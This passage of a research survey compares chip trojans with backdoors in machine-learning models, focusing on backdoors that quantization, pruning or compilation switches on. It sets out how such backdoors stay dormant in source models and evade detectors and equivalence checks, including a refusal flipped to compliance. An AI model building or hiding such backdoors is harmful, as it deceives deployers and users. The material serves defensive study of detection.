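Chip research offers less on malicious design software than on malicious circuit blocks. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, calls the Trust-Hub collection the de facto standard for testing defences. In 2017, Shakya and colleagues counted 80 trojans in the collection from the design phase, 8 from fabrication and none at the level of the design software.

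### Which checks can work

Polian and colleagues identify which descriptions of a chip, from the specification to the silicon, each kind of trojan corrupts. A foundry trojan corrupts only the silicon, so simulation and equivalence checking on the design files will not reveal it. A trojan in a bought netlist corrupts the netlist, the layout and the silicon, but not the RTL.

To find a trojan by comparison, an engineer has to compare a description from before the insertion point with one from after it, so detection depends on where the corruption enters, regardless of who is responsible. Polian and colleagues were surprised to conclude from this that a bad netlist from a vendor poses the same detection problem as one from a compromised design tool. In both cases, the RTL is clean and everything after it is corrupt.

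Comparing the source model with the deployed model can reveal a backdoor inserted by a hostile converter, because the source model comes from before the insertion. If the source model already contains the backdoor, both models come from after the insertion. On a chip, comparing two descriptions from after the insertion would usually be useless, because both would contain the same trojan and would match.

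Transformation-triggered backdoors are an exception, because the source model behaves well and the deployed model does not. The attacker had to make the source model behave well to get it through testing, and so provided an example of correct behaviour, which the buyer of a bad circuit block does not have. Seo and colleagues do not trust the source model's weights, but their repair relies on its calculations as a guide to what the quantized model should have done.

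The exception has limits. Comparing the two versions would not reveal an ordinary backdoor that is active in both, and it would reveal a backdoor that also needs an input phrase only on inputs that contain the phrase. Even so, the table below shows that which party is hostile matters a great deal for some checks and not at all for others.

| Check | Hostile source model, honest converter | Honest source model, hostile converter |
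|---|---|---|
| Test how the source model behaves | Misses the backdoor | Misses the backdoor |
| Inspect the source model's weights | May reveal the cause | Misses it, because the weights are clean |
| Convert the source model again with trusted software | Can reproduce the backdoor | Gives a clean model |
| Compare the source and deployed models | Can reveal a difference | Can reveal a difference |
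| Test how the deployed model behaves | Can reveal the backdoor | Can reveal the backdoor |

Securing the conversion software would protect a company against a hostile converter but not against a hostile source model, because in the second case the converter works as its makers intended. A company that does not know which threat it faces gets more from checking the deployed model than from securing the converter.

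Inspecting the source is hard in both fields, but for different reasons. Shakya and colleagues note that most purchased circuit blocks arrive encrypted or as finished layouts, so the buyer cannot see inside them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see every weight but cannot tell from the weights what the model will do. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models when testers had a reference set of other models, and much less well on large, complex models.

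### How alike are the two kinds of trojan?

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) compared model backdoors to hardware trojans by treating a neural network as a block from an untrusted vendor. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and used printed digits as the trigger, which activated the backdoor more than 99% of the time. They noted that both kinds of trojan leave the product working correctly on the vast majority of inputs and activate only in rare conditions.

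Neither similarity holds up well for transformation-triggered backdoors. Quantization is routine, and after it many of these models misbehave on ordinary inputs.

Liu and colleagues also named two differences. The first is that people tolerate occasional mistakes from a neural network, so a wrong answer is not good evidence of tampering, whereas a chip that adds two numbers incorrectly is plainly faulty. This applies equally to transformation-triggered backdoors, especially because honest quantization also changes some answers. The second is that a buyer who cannot build the network has no golden reference to compare it with. A transformation-triggered backdoor leaves the buyer slightly better off in this respect, because the source model's good behaviour can partly serve as a reference.

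One of their remedies was to train the network further on legitimate data, which cut the trojan's success rate from over 99% to under 6% while accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. The same remedy could switch on a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so defences need fresh testing before anyone uses them against backdoors triggered by deployment transformations.

Pan and Mishra later compare AI and hardware trojans in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, and add that a rogue employee or an outside supplier could insert either kind. This similarity does carry over. The one major difference they see is that AI trojans mainly cause wrong predictions, while hardware trojans can also leak information or deny service. Language models have narrowed that difference, since a model that refuses harmless requests is denying service, and an agent that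 issues an attacker's commands could well leak data.

The shared word "trojan" may make hardware trojans and model backdoors look more alike than they are. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) call malicious changes to weights "software Trojans" and distinguish them from trojans in the circuits that run a network. They argue that hardware trojans create threats with no software equivalent, since an attacker can change how an individual neuron works as well as its weights. A chip attacker also often adds gates, whereas neural networks are vulnerable because they are opaque and already contain many redundant neurons, according to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024).

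The TrojAI programme's findings support the objection more strongly. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural" trojans that nobody planted, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Shakya and colleagues define a hardware trojan as an intentional change. Gates that appear in a chip but not in its design are a sign of tampering, whereas a trigger-like weakness in a model does not show tampering.

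Removal also differs between chips and models. An owner who still has a clean design can replace a trojaned chip by ordering another from a different foundry. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a trojan from a model as an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains.

The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt hardware methods that look for added parts, since a backdoored model may have none. It is a weaker objection to the reasoning about suppliers. Which comparisons can reveal tampering depends on who handled the product and in what order. That reasoning works for a file of weights as well as for a chip, provided the defender accounts for the possibility that the source model behaves well even though its weights were altered.

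## Trojans switched on by design tools, and equivalence checking

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers published two FPGA trojans that stay inactive until late in the process of turning a design into a working device, much as some model backdoors stay inactive until quantization. They also published an equivalence-checking defence against the first trojan. Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. Chip designers use it to confirm that their tools have not changed what a design computes, and a version that worked on large neural networks would be very useful to anyone who compresses or compiles them.

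### Three FPGA results, 2016 to 2021

A synthesis tool turns an FPGA design into a netlist, and a place-and-route tool turns the netlist into a bitstream. Loading the bitstream programs the device. Along the way, engineers can simulate the design or compare it with its specification.

Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch (2016), in *Malicious LUT*, demonstrated a trojan that passes all of those comparisons. It matches the specification at every stage until the place-and-route tool writes the bitstream, and from then on its payload is always active. If an engineer could simulate every possible input, they would eventually find a trojan with an ordinary trigger but not this one, because the design doesn't break its specification until after the simulations are over.

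Corbett, writing for Engineers Australia, reported one commentator's view that only a formal equivalence check between the final design and the bitstream could catch this trojan. FPGA makers did not publish their bitstream formats, so nobody else could build a tool to run that check.

Three years later, Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2019), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*, detected the trojan before the device was programmed. They checked the bitstream itself using proof-carrying hardware, a method in which the supplier of a circuit also provides a proof about it. The check warns designers whose tools are infected and stops dishonest designers from selling infected circuits to unsuspecting customers.

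In 2021 Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner got around their own defence. *Malicious Routing* presents a trojan that is present but inactive in the finished bitstream and becomes active only while someone is programming the device. It needs no trigger circuit, and neither conventional testing nor the bitstream-level methods of the time could prevent it.

Each of these checks covers only the stage at which engineers run it. Simulating the netlist and proving a property of the bitstream both gave correct results for their stages, but in each case the trojan became active one step later. For the bitstream, that step was loading it into the device.

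A quantized file may not be a model's final form either. Some programs quantize the weights while loading them into memory, so there is never a quantized file to test. Some compilers translate the model on the user's machine, just before it first runs. A company that tests its quantized file and then compiles it for a different processor has not tested the version that will run.

### How equivalence checking works

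Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a synthesis tool has preserved a circuit with 64 input wires and one output. The engineer gives a checking program the circuits from before and after synthesis. The program connects the same 64 inputs to both circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. Engineers call this arrangement a miter. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes the added gate output 1.

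Trying every input would take far too long, since 64 wires can carry about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different patterns. The program instead uses a solver, which analyzes the circuits' logic and can rule out huge groups of inputs at once. If the solver finds an input on which the circuits differ, it returns that input as a counterexample, which the engineer can replay to see what went wrong. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits match on every possible input.

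Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. A tool might rebuild it from different gates, so that it outputs 0 when either input is 0 and 1 otherwise. The two circuits look different but always give the same output for the same inputs, and a solver can prove this.

Suppose a malicious tool adds gates to the 64-input circuit that flip the output for a single secret pattern. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including that pattern, but a solver that finishes its search will always find it. This makes equivalence checking attractive against trojans, whose triggers are rare by design.

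Most circuits also have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs. For these circuits, the checker pairs up the storage elements of the two designs and tries to prove that if every pair holds equal values now, every pair will still match after the next clock tick. The pairing is much easier if the elements have kept their names.

Equivalence checking also needs a trusted design to compare against. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* that a trojan-free version is often unavailable. They instead compare a suspect circuit with a second copy of itself. Both copies receive the same inputs, but the solver may give each a different history. If some history can activate a trojan, the solver can set one copy to the moment the trojan activates and leave the trojan dormant in the other, and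 the two copies will then behave differently.

The method works for circuits whose outputs should not depend on earlier inputs, such as encryption units, and it found every trojan of the kind it targets in the accelerators on Trust-Hub. It compares two copies of a circuit, which should match exactly. A source model and its quantized copy form a similar pair, but they never quite match.

### Proof-carrying hardware and closed formats

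A solver may take hours to find a proof, but checking the proof is much quicker, because a program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Proof-carrying hardware relies on this difference. The producer and the customer first agree on a specification. The producer then builds a miter from the specification and the finished circuit, runs the solver, and sends the customer the proof along with the circuit.

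The customer then rebuilds the miter from their own copy of the specification and the bitstream they received, and checks the proof against the rebuilt miter. If the producer proved something about a different circuit, the check fails. The customer therefore has to trust their own proof checker and the program they use to read the bitstream, but not the producer or the producer's design software.

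Reading the bitstream is often the obstacle. *On the Detection and Circumvention of Bitstream-level Trojans in FPGAs* (Ahmed and Platzner, 2022) describes a complete procedure for only one FPGA family, the iCE40. Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (*Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, 2021) used the same family because an open-source project can turn its bitstreams back into netlists. They wrote that their work would not have been feasible five years earlier.

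Even with a readable bitstream, the comparison was difficult. The recovered netlist had lost all the original signal names, so Cahill and colleagues could not pick out one sensitive part and had to compare the whole circuit. Ordinary optimization also interfered. In a simple counter the team built to blink a light, the commercial design tool removed one redundant storage element, and this harmless change made an equivalence check fail. The checkers also could not handle modern FPGA designs, which can contain millions of gates.

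The team got the check to work by first optimizing the design with open-source software, which left the commercial tool less to change, and then comparing the bitstream with the optimized version. On their benchmark circuits, their procedures detected the malicious changes they had inserted during compilation. They also tried having the commercial tool report what it had built and checking that report, which is easier but doesn't help if the report is false.

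The common file formats for open-weight models are public, so closed formats are not an obstacle. Proof-carrying would also suit model hubs, where a publisher could compute a proof once and thousands of users could check it with little computation. But the publisher would need a precise statement to prove, and it is hard to say what that statement should be for a compressed model.

### Why quantization needs a tolerance

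After circuit synthesis, a single differing output shows that something is wrong. Quantization and pruning, however, normally change a model's outputs, so an equivalence checker that could handle a language model and its 4-bit copy would find a counterexample almost immediately, whether or not anyone had planted a backdoor.

The requirement therefore has to be weaker. Typically, the checker tries to prove that the scores of the two models never differ by more than a tolerance ε on a given set of inputs. That is, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the set, where f is the source model and g is the compressed one.

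It is hard to choose ε, because a tolerance large enough for benign compression to pass may also let a planted behaviour pass. Suppose a source model gives "refuse" a score of 3.1 and "comply" a score of 3.0. If quantization moves each score by 0.1, the scores can swap, and the model then complies instead of refusing. The pair of models still passes at a tolerance of 0.1. In a language model the effect can grow because each word influences the next, so an answer that begins with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that begins with "Sorry".

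Hardware engineers rarely face this choice, which is the main reason equivalence checking doesn't carry over directly to quantization and pruning. It carries over even less well to fine-tuning and merging, because they are meant to change the model.

### Compilation, the closer match

Compilation should be the easiest transformation to check, because it should cause only small rounding differences from regrouping the arithmetic. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

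Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | Identical scores on every possible input |
| Decision equivalence | The same final answer on every possible input |
| Observable decision equivalence | The same final answer on the inputs that somebody tested |

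The tests covered three widely used compilers and three image classifiers, on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, with 100 pictures each time. Compilation always changed the scores, by less than a millionth, but never changed the final answers. The compilers therefore met only the weakest standard, which people in practice treat as if it were decision equivalence.

Even without an attacker, agreement on 100 inputs is weak evidence that compilation preserved a model's answers. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if compilation changed 1% of the answers, 100 random inputs would show no change 37% of the time. The paper's statistical test gives proper error limits, and in 817 of 840 cases it accepted that compilation changed at most one answer in a thousand. But the test samples inputs at random near a known one, so it would probably miss a trigger that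 only an attacker knows.

Chen and colleagues then showed that an attacker could exploit differences this small. They altered six image classifiers and compiled each with the same three compilers on both kinds of processor, for 36 combinations. They did not tamper with the compilers. Before compilation, images with the trigger received the attacker's label at most 11% of the time, no more often than by chance. After compilation, they received it 97 to 100% of the time. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean ones.

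Comparing the two versions on ordinary pictures would not have exposed the altered models. They gave the same label before and after compilation on at least 99.91% of clean test pictures, compared with at least 99.94% for clean models, so their few disagreements would have looked like normal rounding differences.

The backdoor can also depend on which compiler and processor the user chooses. The team prepared one model for a single compiler on a graphics processor, where the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. With five other combinations of compiler and processor, it worked about 11% of the time, close to chance. A tester who compiled the model for a laptop would have learned almost nothing about the server version, just as checking an FPGA netlist revealed nothing about the bitstream.

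The attack also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that the team used to classify text. The trigger's success rate was between 1 and 19% before compilation and 99% afterwards. The team did not test models that write text.

The study also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had altered, and found patterns in 31 of them that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the patterns were fairly large and worked where the model was almost undecided between two answers, so a tiny shift in the scores was enough to change the answer. Someone searching an unaltered model also can't choose the trigger and the answer, as an attacker who plants a backdoor can. Still, compilers can change some decisions even in popular models that nobody has tampered with.

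Further training weakened the planted backdoors without removing them. In three models, their success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, where chance would give about 10%, 10% and 1%. Chen and colleagues also considered formal verification of the compiler, but existing tools look for logical mistakes, such as an incorrect simplification. Here the compiler works as its designers intended, and the model turns an otherwise harmless rounding difference into a different answer.

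Equivalence checking for logical mistakes has reached models of a realistic size. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a checker that compares two programs for running the same language model. Emerge first matches the programs' inputs and weights, then works forward through the calculations, looking for steps that produce the same values. When two steps seem to match, it proposes a general rule that would make them equal and tries to prove the rule with a solver. If an operation is too opaque for the solver, it tests the rule on random values instead.

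Emerge established equivalence for models of up to 12 billion weights, and the largest took less than six minutes. It also found ten of 13 known bugs and eight previously unreported ones, including cases where one program applied a setting and the other did not. Some of these bugs appear only with unusual settings or long inputs, so users might not have noticed them for a long time.

Equivalence is a weaker claim here than it is for circuits. Of the 86 rules that Emerge used on the five full models, it proved 64 and only tested the other 22. By default it treats two values as matching if they are within about 0.01 of each other, but Chen and colleagues' backdoors depended on differences thousands of times smaller. It also checks only the calculations that its test inputs cause the model to run, and it missed two known bugs for this reason. Zhan, Xia and Hu identify a particular problem with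 models that send different inputs through different groups of weights.

A checker like Emerge would therefore be good at catching a hostile or faulty program that skips or adds a step. It would not detect a backdoor in the weights that depends on rounding, since both programs carry out the same mathematics on the same weights.

### Formal bounds on quantization error

Other researchers have tried to prove limits on how much a quantized network's output can differ from the original's. Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other gives loose limits. If both networks can output anything from 0 to 10, subtraction allows a difference of up to 10 in either direction, even if the two never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

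A better method tracks the difference between the two networks directly, layer by layer. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) called this differential verification and developed tighter approximations for comparing networks of similar structure, such as a network and its compressed copy. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) adapted the idea to networks that store both their weights and their intermediate results with fewer bits.

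The user gives the program a network, its quantized copy, a starting input, a radius and an error limit. The radius defines a region of inputs, such as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the starting picture by more than three brightness levels out of 256. For each neuron, the program calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the difference between the neuron's values in the two networks for every input in that region. It uses the intervals in one layer to calculate those in the next. In the paper's small worked example, the quantized output is at most 0.245 below the original and at most 0.118 above it.

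If the final interval lies within the error limit, the program has proved that the limit holds. If not, the limit may still hold, because the intervals include some differences that can never occur. The program then translates the problem into equations and inequalities for a solver. Given enough time, the solver will determine whether the limit holds, but this step is much slower.

The largest network in the tests had about 4 million weights and recognized handwritten digits. The researchers ran only the faster first step on it, testing 150 combinations of picture and error limit. At 8 bits, this step proved the limit for 27 combinations, taking about four and a half minutes each on average. At 4 bits, it proved one. On a network with about 80,000 weights, it proved 136 at 8 bits and 88 at 4 bits. Some of the unproved limits may have been false, so these figures don't show exactly how often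 the method failed. But it clearly proved fewer limits as the networks grew.

The largest network used with the full method, including the slow step, had about 670,000 weights. Many of the quantization experiments used language models with 8 billion weights, roughly 12,000 times as many.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) improved the bounds on small networks by replacing separate intervals with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that track how the uncertainties in different neurons are related. The paper tested ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. For the smallest region, its tighter method confined the error to an interval 1.4 wide on average, compared with 8.5 for *QEBVerif*'s method.

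The bounds loosened quickly as the region grew. When Debbas and colleagues let each input vary by about 0.1 instead of 0.01, the average width rose to 706, and the older method did better at 435. Neither figure is much use, because *QEBVerif* aimed to prove limits of 0.05 to 0.4 on networks from the same collection. Speed is not the only problem, since a fast, rougher version of the new method took two milliseconds on average. The approximations add up from layer to layer, and large language models have many more layers than these networks.

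Even if bounds of this kind worked on larger models, they would, like Evans and Tanner's guarantee, cover only inputs at or near one the tester has chosen. A bound around a picture would not cover the same picture with a white square in the corner, because the two are too far apart. For text, it is unclear what a small region should be, since replacing one word with another is not a small numerical change.

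*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by comparing pruned networks with their originals. It ties the guarantee to the network's confidence, so the guarantee can cover large parts of the input space and not just the surroundings of chosen points. This suits backdoors better than a limit on the scores. If a source model refuses a request with high confidence and its pruned copy complies, the pair should fail, but a switch between two nearly tied answers need not count against it. Such a guarantee would not cover inputs on which the source model's top answers are nearly tied, and Chen and colleagues found that ordinary compilation could change popular models' answers on those inputs.

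## Functional testing and the search for rare triggers

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model and its compressed copy behave alike, so people check a model mostly by running it and looking at its answers. Chip makers also run many tests, and researchers have measured how often those tests miss a trojan.

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar warned that tests for manufacturing faults guarantee nothing about trojans. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues simulated small trojans in eight standard test circuits. Each trojan activated only when four signals inside the circuit took unusual values at the same moment. Fault tests exposed only 13% of these trojans on average, because engineers who write such tests have no reason to produce a rare combination of fault-free signals.

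### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Suppose a trigger has probability p of occurring in any one random test. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. This requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) tests, which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Chance per test | Tests needed | Time at a million tests per second |
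|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 3 seconds |
| One exact 32-bit value | about 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| One exact 64-bit value | about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.75 million years |

A patient tester could try every value of a 32-bit trigger, but each additional bit doubles the time required and adds very few gates to the trojan. Some triggers also depend on time. For example, a trojan that counts clock ticks with a 40-bit counter activates after about 18 minutes on a chip that runs at a billion ticks per second. A tester who restarts the chip every ten minutes will never trigger it.

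Testing for every possible trojan isn't practical either. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that about a hundred billion different trojans are possible in a circuit with just 451 gates, even counting only those with four or fewer trigger signals.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

A tester who has the design can do better than random testing. MERO ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence") simulates a trojan-free copy of the circuit with random inputs and notes which internal signals rarely take one of their two values (at most 20% of the time in the main experiments). It then takes the random inputs that produce the largest number of rare values, flips their bits one at a time and keeps each flip that increases that number. It aims to make every rare signal take its rare value at least 1,000 times.

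The program assumes that the attacker built the trigger from rare signals, and it doesn't look for a specific trojan. Exercising each rare signal many times makes the triggering combination more likely. If a trigger uses four independent signals, the expected number of activations is roughly N × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where N is the number of times the tests exercise the first signal and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of the other three. If N is 1,000 and each probability is 0.2, the trojan should activate about eight times. If each probability is 0.03, the expected number falls to 0.027, so the tests would probably miss the trojan.

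On average, MERO exposed 83% of the four-signal trojans with about 14,500 tests, while 100,000 random tests exposed 72%. MERO activated 94% of them. The 11% that it activated but did not expose altered a signal inside the circuit, but the change never reached an output where a tester could see it.

MERO also did better than random testing on trojans that activate only after a rare condition has occurred several times. In three larger circuits, when the condition had to occur often enough to step a counter through 32 states, MERO exposed 88% of the trojans, compared with 78% for random testing.

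A careful attacker would choose rarer triggers than most of these. In *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Genetic Algorithm*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on triggers with a probability of about one in a million or less. MERO's best coverage stayed below 50% on a moderately sized circuit. They had more success combining an evolutionary search with the kind of solver that equivalence checkers use.

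### Tools that look for idle logic

A trojan has to stay inactive during testing. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) presents unused circuit identification (UCI), a method that uses this inactivity to look for trojans. The tool lists every pair of signals in which one feeds into the other, directly or through other logic. While the design team's normal tests run, it removes each pair whose values ever differ. If a pair's values match throughout the tests, a wire could have replaced the logic between the two signals without changing any result, so UCI flags that logic as suspicious.

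The system built by Hicks and colleagues then replaced the flagged logic with a wire. In case the logic was legitimate, they added a check that hands control to software whenever the missing logic would have changed the result. On an open-source processor, this stopped all three trojans the team had built, although in one case the processor could not continue running afterwards.

The team also considered a simpler check, looking for lines of the design's code that the tests never run. They rejected it because an attacker can write a trojan whose every line runs harmlessly during testing.

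Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013), in *VeriTrust*, looked for idle inputs instead of idle logic. They pointed out that verification checks whether a chip performs its specified functions, not whether it has extra ones. Their tool tracks which combinations of input values the tests have exercised and ignores the circuit's behaviour for the rest. If the tested behaviour doesn't depend on an input, that input may be part of a trigger. Incomplete tests cause false alarms, because a legitimate input can also look useless if no test needed it.

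FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification) doesn't need any tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues explain in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that it estimates how often flipping one input of a circuit would change the output, across the possible values of the other inputs. In a two-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output half the time. In a circuit that recognises one exact 32-bit value, flipping an input changes the output only if the other 31 already match, which is true of about one combination in 2.1 billion. FANCI flags wires whose inputs have very little influence. Legitimate circuits also contain rarely used logic, so an engineer still has to examine the flagged wires.

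### An organised attempt to beat FANCI

In 2013 a Columbia University team tested its FANCI tool in the Embedded Systems Challenge, a contest where research groups from several continents tried to get backdoors past the tool. The attackers could choose or create any design, and each submission contained exactly one backdoor. Triggers had to be digital, which ruled out temperature and other physical conditions. The defenders had about three days for all the submissions, with roughly an hour of manual work on each. Some designs arrived without source code or a specification.

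Attackers earned points only for backdoors that went undetected. They got one point for a backdoor that was frequently active and five for one that even high-quality testing would miss.

FANCI caught all the stealthy backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. For example, a University of Central Florida team built a backdoor triggered by a 66-bit code. Random testing would need about 2 × 10²⁰ attempts to have a good chance of finding it, but the defenders easily noticed its 66-input gate. FANCI missed the team's two frequently active backdoors, including one activated by the chip's reset signal.

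A New York University team built three backdoors, two of which the defenders analysed after the contest. FANCI detected all three, though two took a lot of manual work to find. The University of Texas at Tyler entry had a trigger that fired often, a type of backdoor that FANCI did not easily detect. The defenders could see from the list of gates that somebody had tampered with the circuit, but they found it hard to work out what the backdoor did.

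The backdoors FANCI misses are less worrying than they sound, because ordinary tests are good at finding behaviour that occurs often. Waksman and colleagues concluded that engineers should use FANCI alongside ordinary testing, and that testers should concentrate on what FANCI is likely to miss.

The contest tested FANCI harder than most detectors are tested, but it has limits as evidence. The defenders ran their own tool, and they analysed some large designs only partially because a full analysis would have taken more than three days. They also knew that every design contained a backdoor, so the contest did not measure how often FANCI would lead an engineer to reject a clean design.

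### When attackers know the detector

About a year after UCI was introduced, a team that included two of its inventors built malicious circuits that it did not flag (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011, *Defeating UCI*). They saw no easy fix, and they thought the main challenge for any later detector would be defining an adequate class of malicious circuits to defend against.

VeriTrust and FANCI did better at first, each flagging every trojan in the Trust-Hub collection. In *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014) then designed trojans that evaded both. They also noted that simply checking for code that tests never run catches many of the Trust-Hub trojans. A perfect score on that collection was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed.

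For model backdoors, too, a high score on a public collection shows how a detector performs against attackers who were not trying to evade it. Someone who plans to publish a malicious model can download the detector and adjust the model until it passes. Zhang and colleagues made this point about FANCI, which an attacker can run without knowing anything about the defender's tests. A private set of test prompts is harder to prepare for, but it helps only if the prompts can trigger the backdoor's behaviour.

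### Plain tests of a deployed model

If a transformation alone activates a backdoor, the deployed model is like the contest entries whose backdoors were frequently active, and plain testing is the right way to find the backdoor. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues counted an attack as working if the behaviour appeared in at least 20% of test cases. At that rate, 14 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same chance would take 63 prompts for the weakest result in the pruning experiments, a McDonald's mention in 4.7% of answers, and about 300 for a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers.

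A tester may see a backdoor's behaviour without recognising it. A chip tester can compare each output with a specification, but no specification lists every acceptable answer from a language model. Someone who reads 300 answers and finds three that mention McDonald's will probably not be suspicious, and insecure code can look ordinary. MERO similarly activated more trojans than it exposed.

Under the 3/p rule, a tester who sees no misbehaviour in 3,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the misbehaviour rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could still misbehave up to about a thousand times a day. The test does not establish a limit for other kinds of prompt.

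If the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input, testers again face the full problem of finding a rare event. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the trigger is one exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ such sequences, so random guessing would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts, or roughly 95,000 years at a thousand answers per second. The true figure could be lower, since real prompts are not random tokens and a model may respond to near matches. But an attacker can also pick a phrase that no ordinary user or tester would type.

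### Reconstructing a trigger

A tester can try to work out a trigger from the model instead of waiting for it to turn up. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to do this for image classifiers. For each label, the program searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any picture. It repeatedly adjusts the patch based on how the network's scores respond, which avoids billions of random guesses, much as a solver does for a circuit.

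Making a clean network label every picture a "stop sign" takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label, so a small patch is enough. The program searches for the smallest patch that works for each label, then flags any label whose patch is much smaller than the rest. The flagged patch is an approximate copy of the trigger.

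Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and that most labels have no backdoor. It also needs a list of labels to check, which language models that write text don't have, and it can't adjust a word gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. It therefore can't be applied directly to most of the models in the recent quantization and pruning experiments.

Even in image classifiers, searching the source model for a trigger can also miss a transformation-triggered backdoor. If the backdoor is inactive in that model, the shortcut the search looks for may not exist yet. This fits the 2021 experiments by Ma and colleagues, in which all four detectors judged the full-precision models clean. The tester therefore has to search the deployed model, where detectors may work less well.

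### Backdoor detectors after quantization

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, studied how quantization affects backdoor detectors. They trained two image classifiers of the same design, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on German traffic signs, and planted an ordinary white-square backdoor in each. The backdoor was active both at full precision and after quantization. They ran Neural Cleanse and four other detectors on each classifier at three levels of precision.

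| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful detections, out of 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Attack success rate, traffic signs | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Normal accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| Normal accuracy, traffic signs | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

Detection fell from 20% to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoors worked as well as before. However, this drop was only two lost detections, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors found nothing at any precision, so their results can't show whether quantization made them worse. Pandey and Ye used standard settings and acknowledge that tuning might have recovered some detections.

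One of the four, based on a defence called fine-pruning, is the closest of these detectors to UCI. It looks for neurons that are almost inactive on clean pictures, because a backdoor may be using them. The idea suits chips better than networks, which contain many redundant neurons even without a backdoor. Removing the inactive neurons can also do harm, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly damaged their own traffic-sign classifier.

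The patch sizes show how Neural Cleanse failed. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the attacker's label needed a patch of size 215.6, while the median for all labels was 282.1. At 8 bits, the patch size was exactly 27.9 for every label, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye think the coarse weights gave the search no useful feedback, so it returned the same meaningless answer for each label.

That explanation suggests a problem with running the search on an 8-bit model, not that the backdoor itself had become harder to detect. The 4-bit results support this reading. In those tests, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4 bits but calculated in full precision, and Neural Cleanse still caught the traffic-sign backdoor. It missed the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but rounding had cut that model's accuracy to 53%, too low for anyone to deploy it.

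The study is too small to establish how detectors in general respond to quantization. It covers one type of attack and one network design, and it includes no clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rates. Some support comes from a 2024 evaluation of four defences, led by Ma and cited by Pandey and Ye, which also found worse performance on quantized models.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization and also testing the exact configuration that will be deployed, including its precision and hardware. The two recommendations address different threats. An ordinary backdoor is present both before and after quantization, so it makes sense to look for it in the source model, where the detector works best. A backdoor that quantization activates may leave nothing to detect in the source model, so the tester has to examine the deployed one. A company that downloads a model from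 a stranger usually can't tell which kind it might contain, so it needs to do both.

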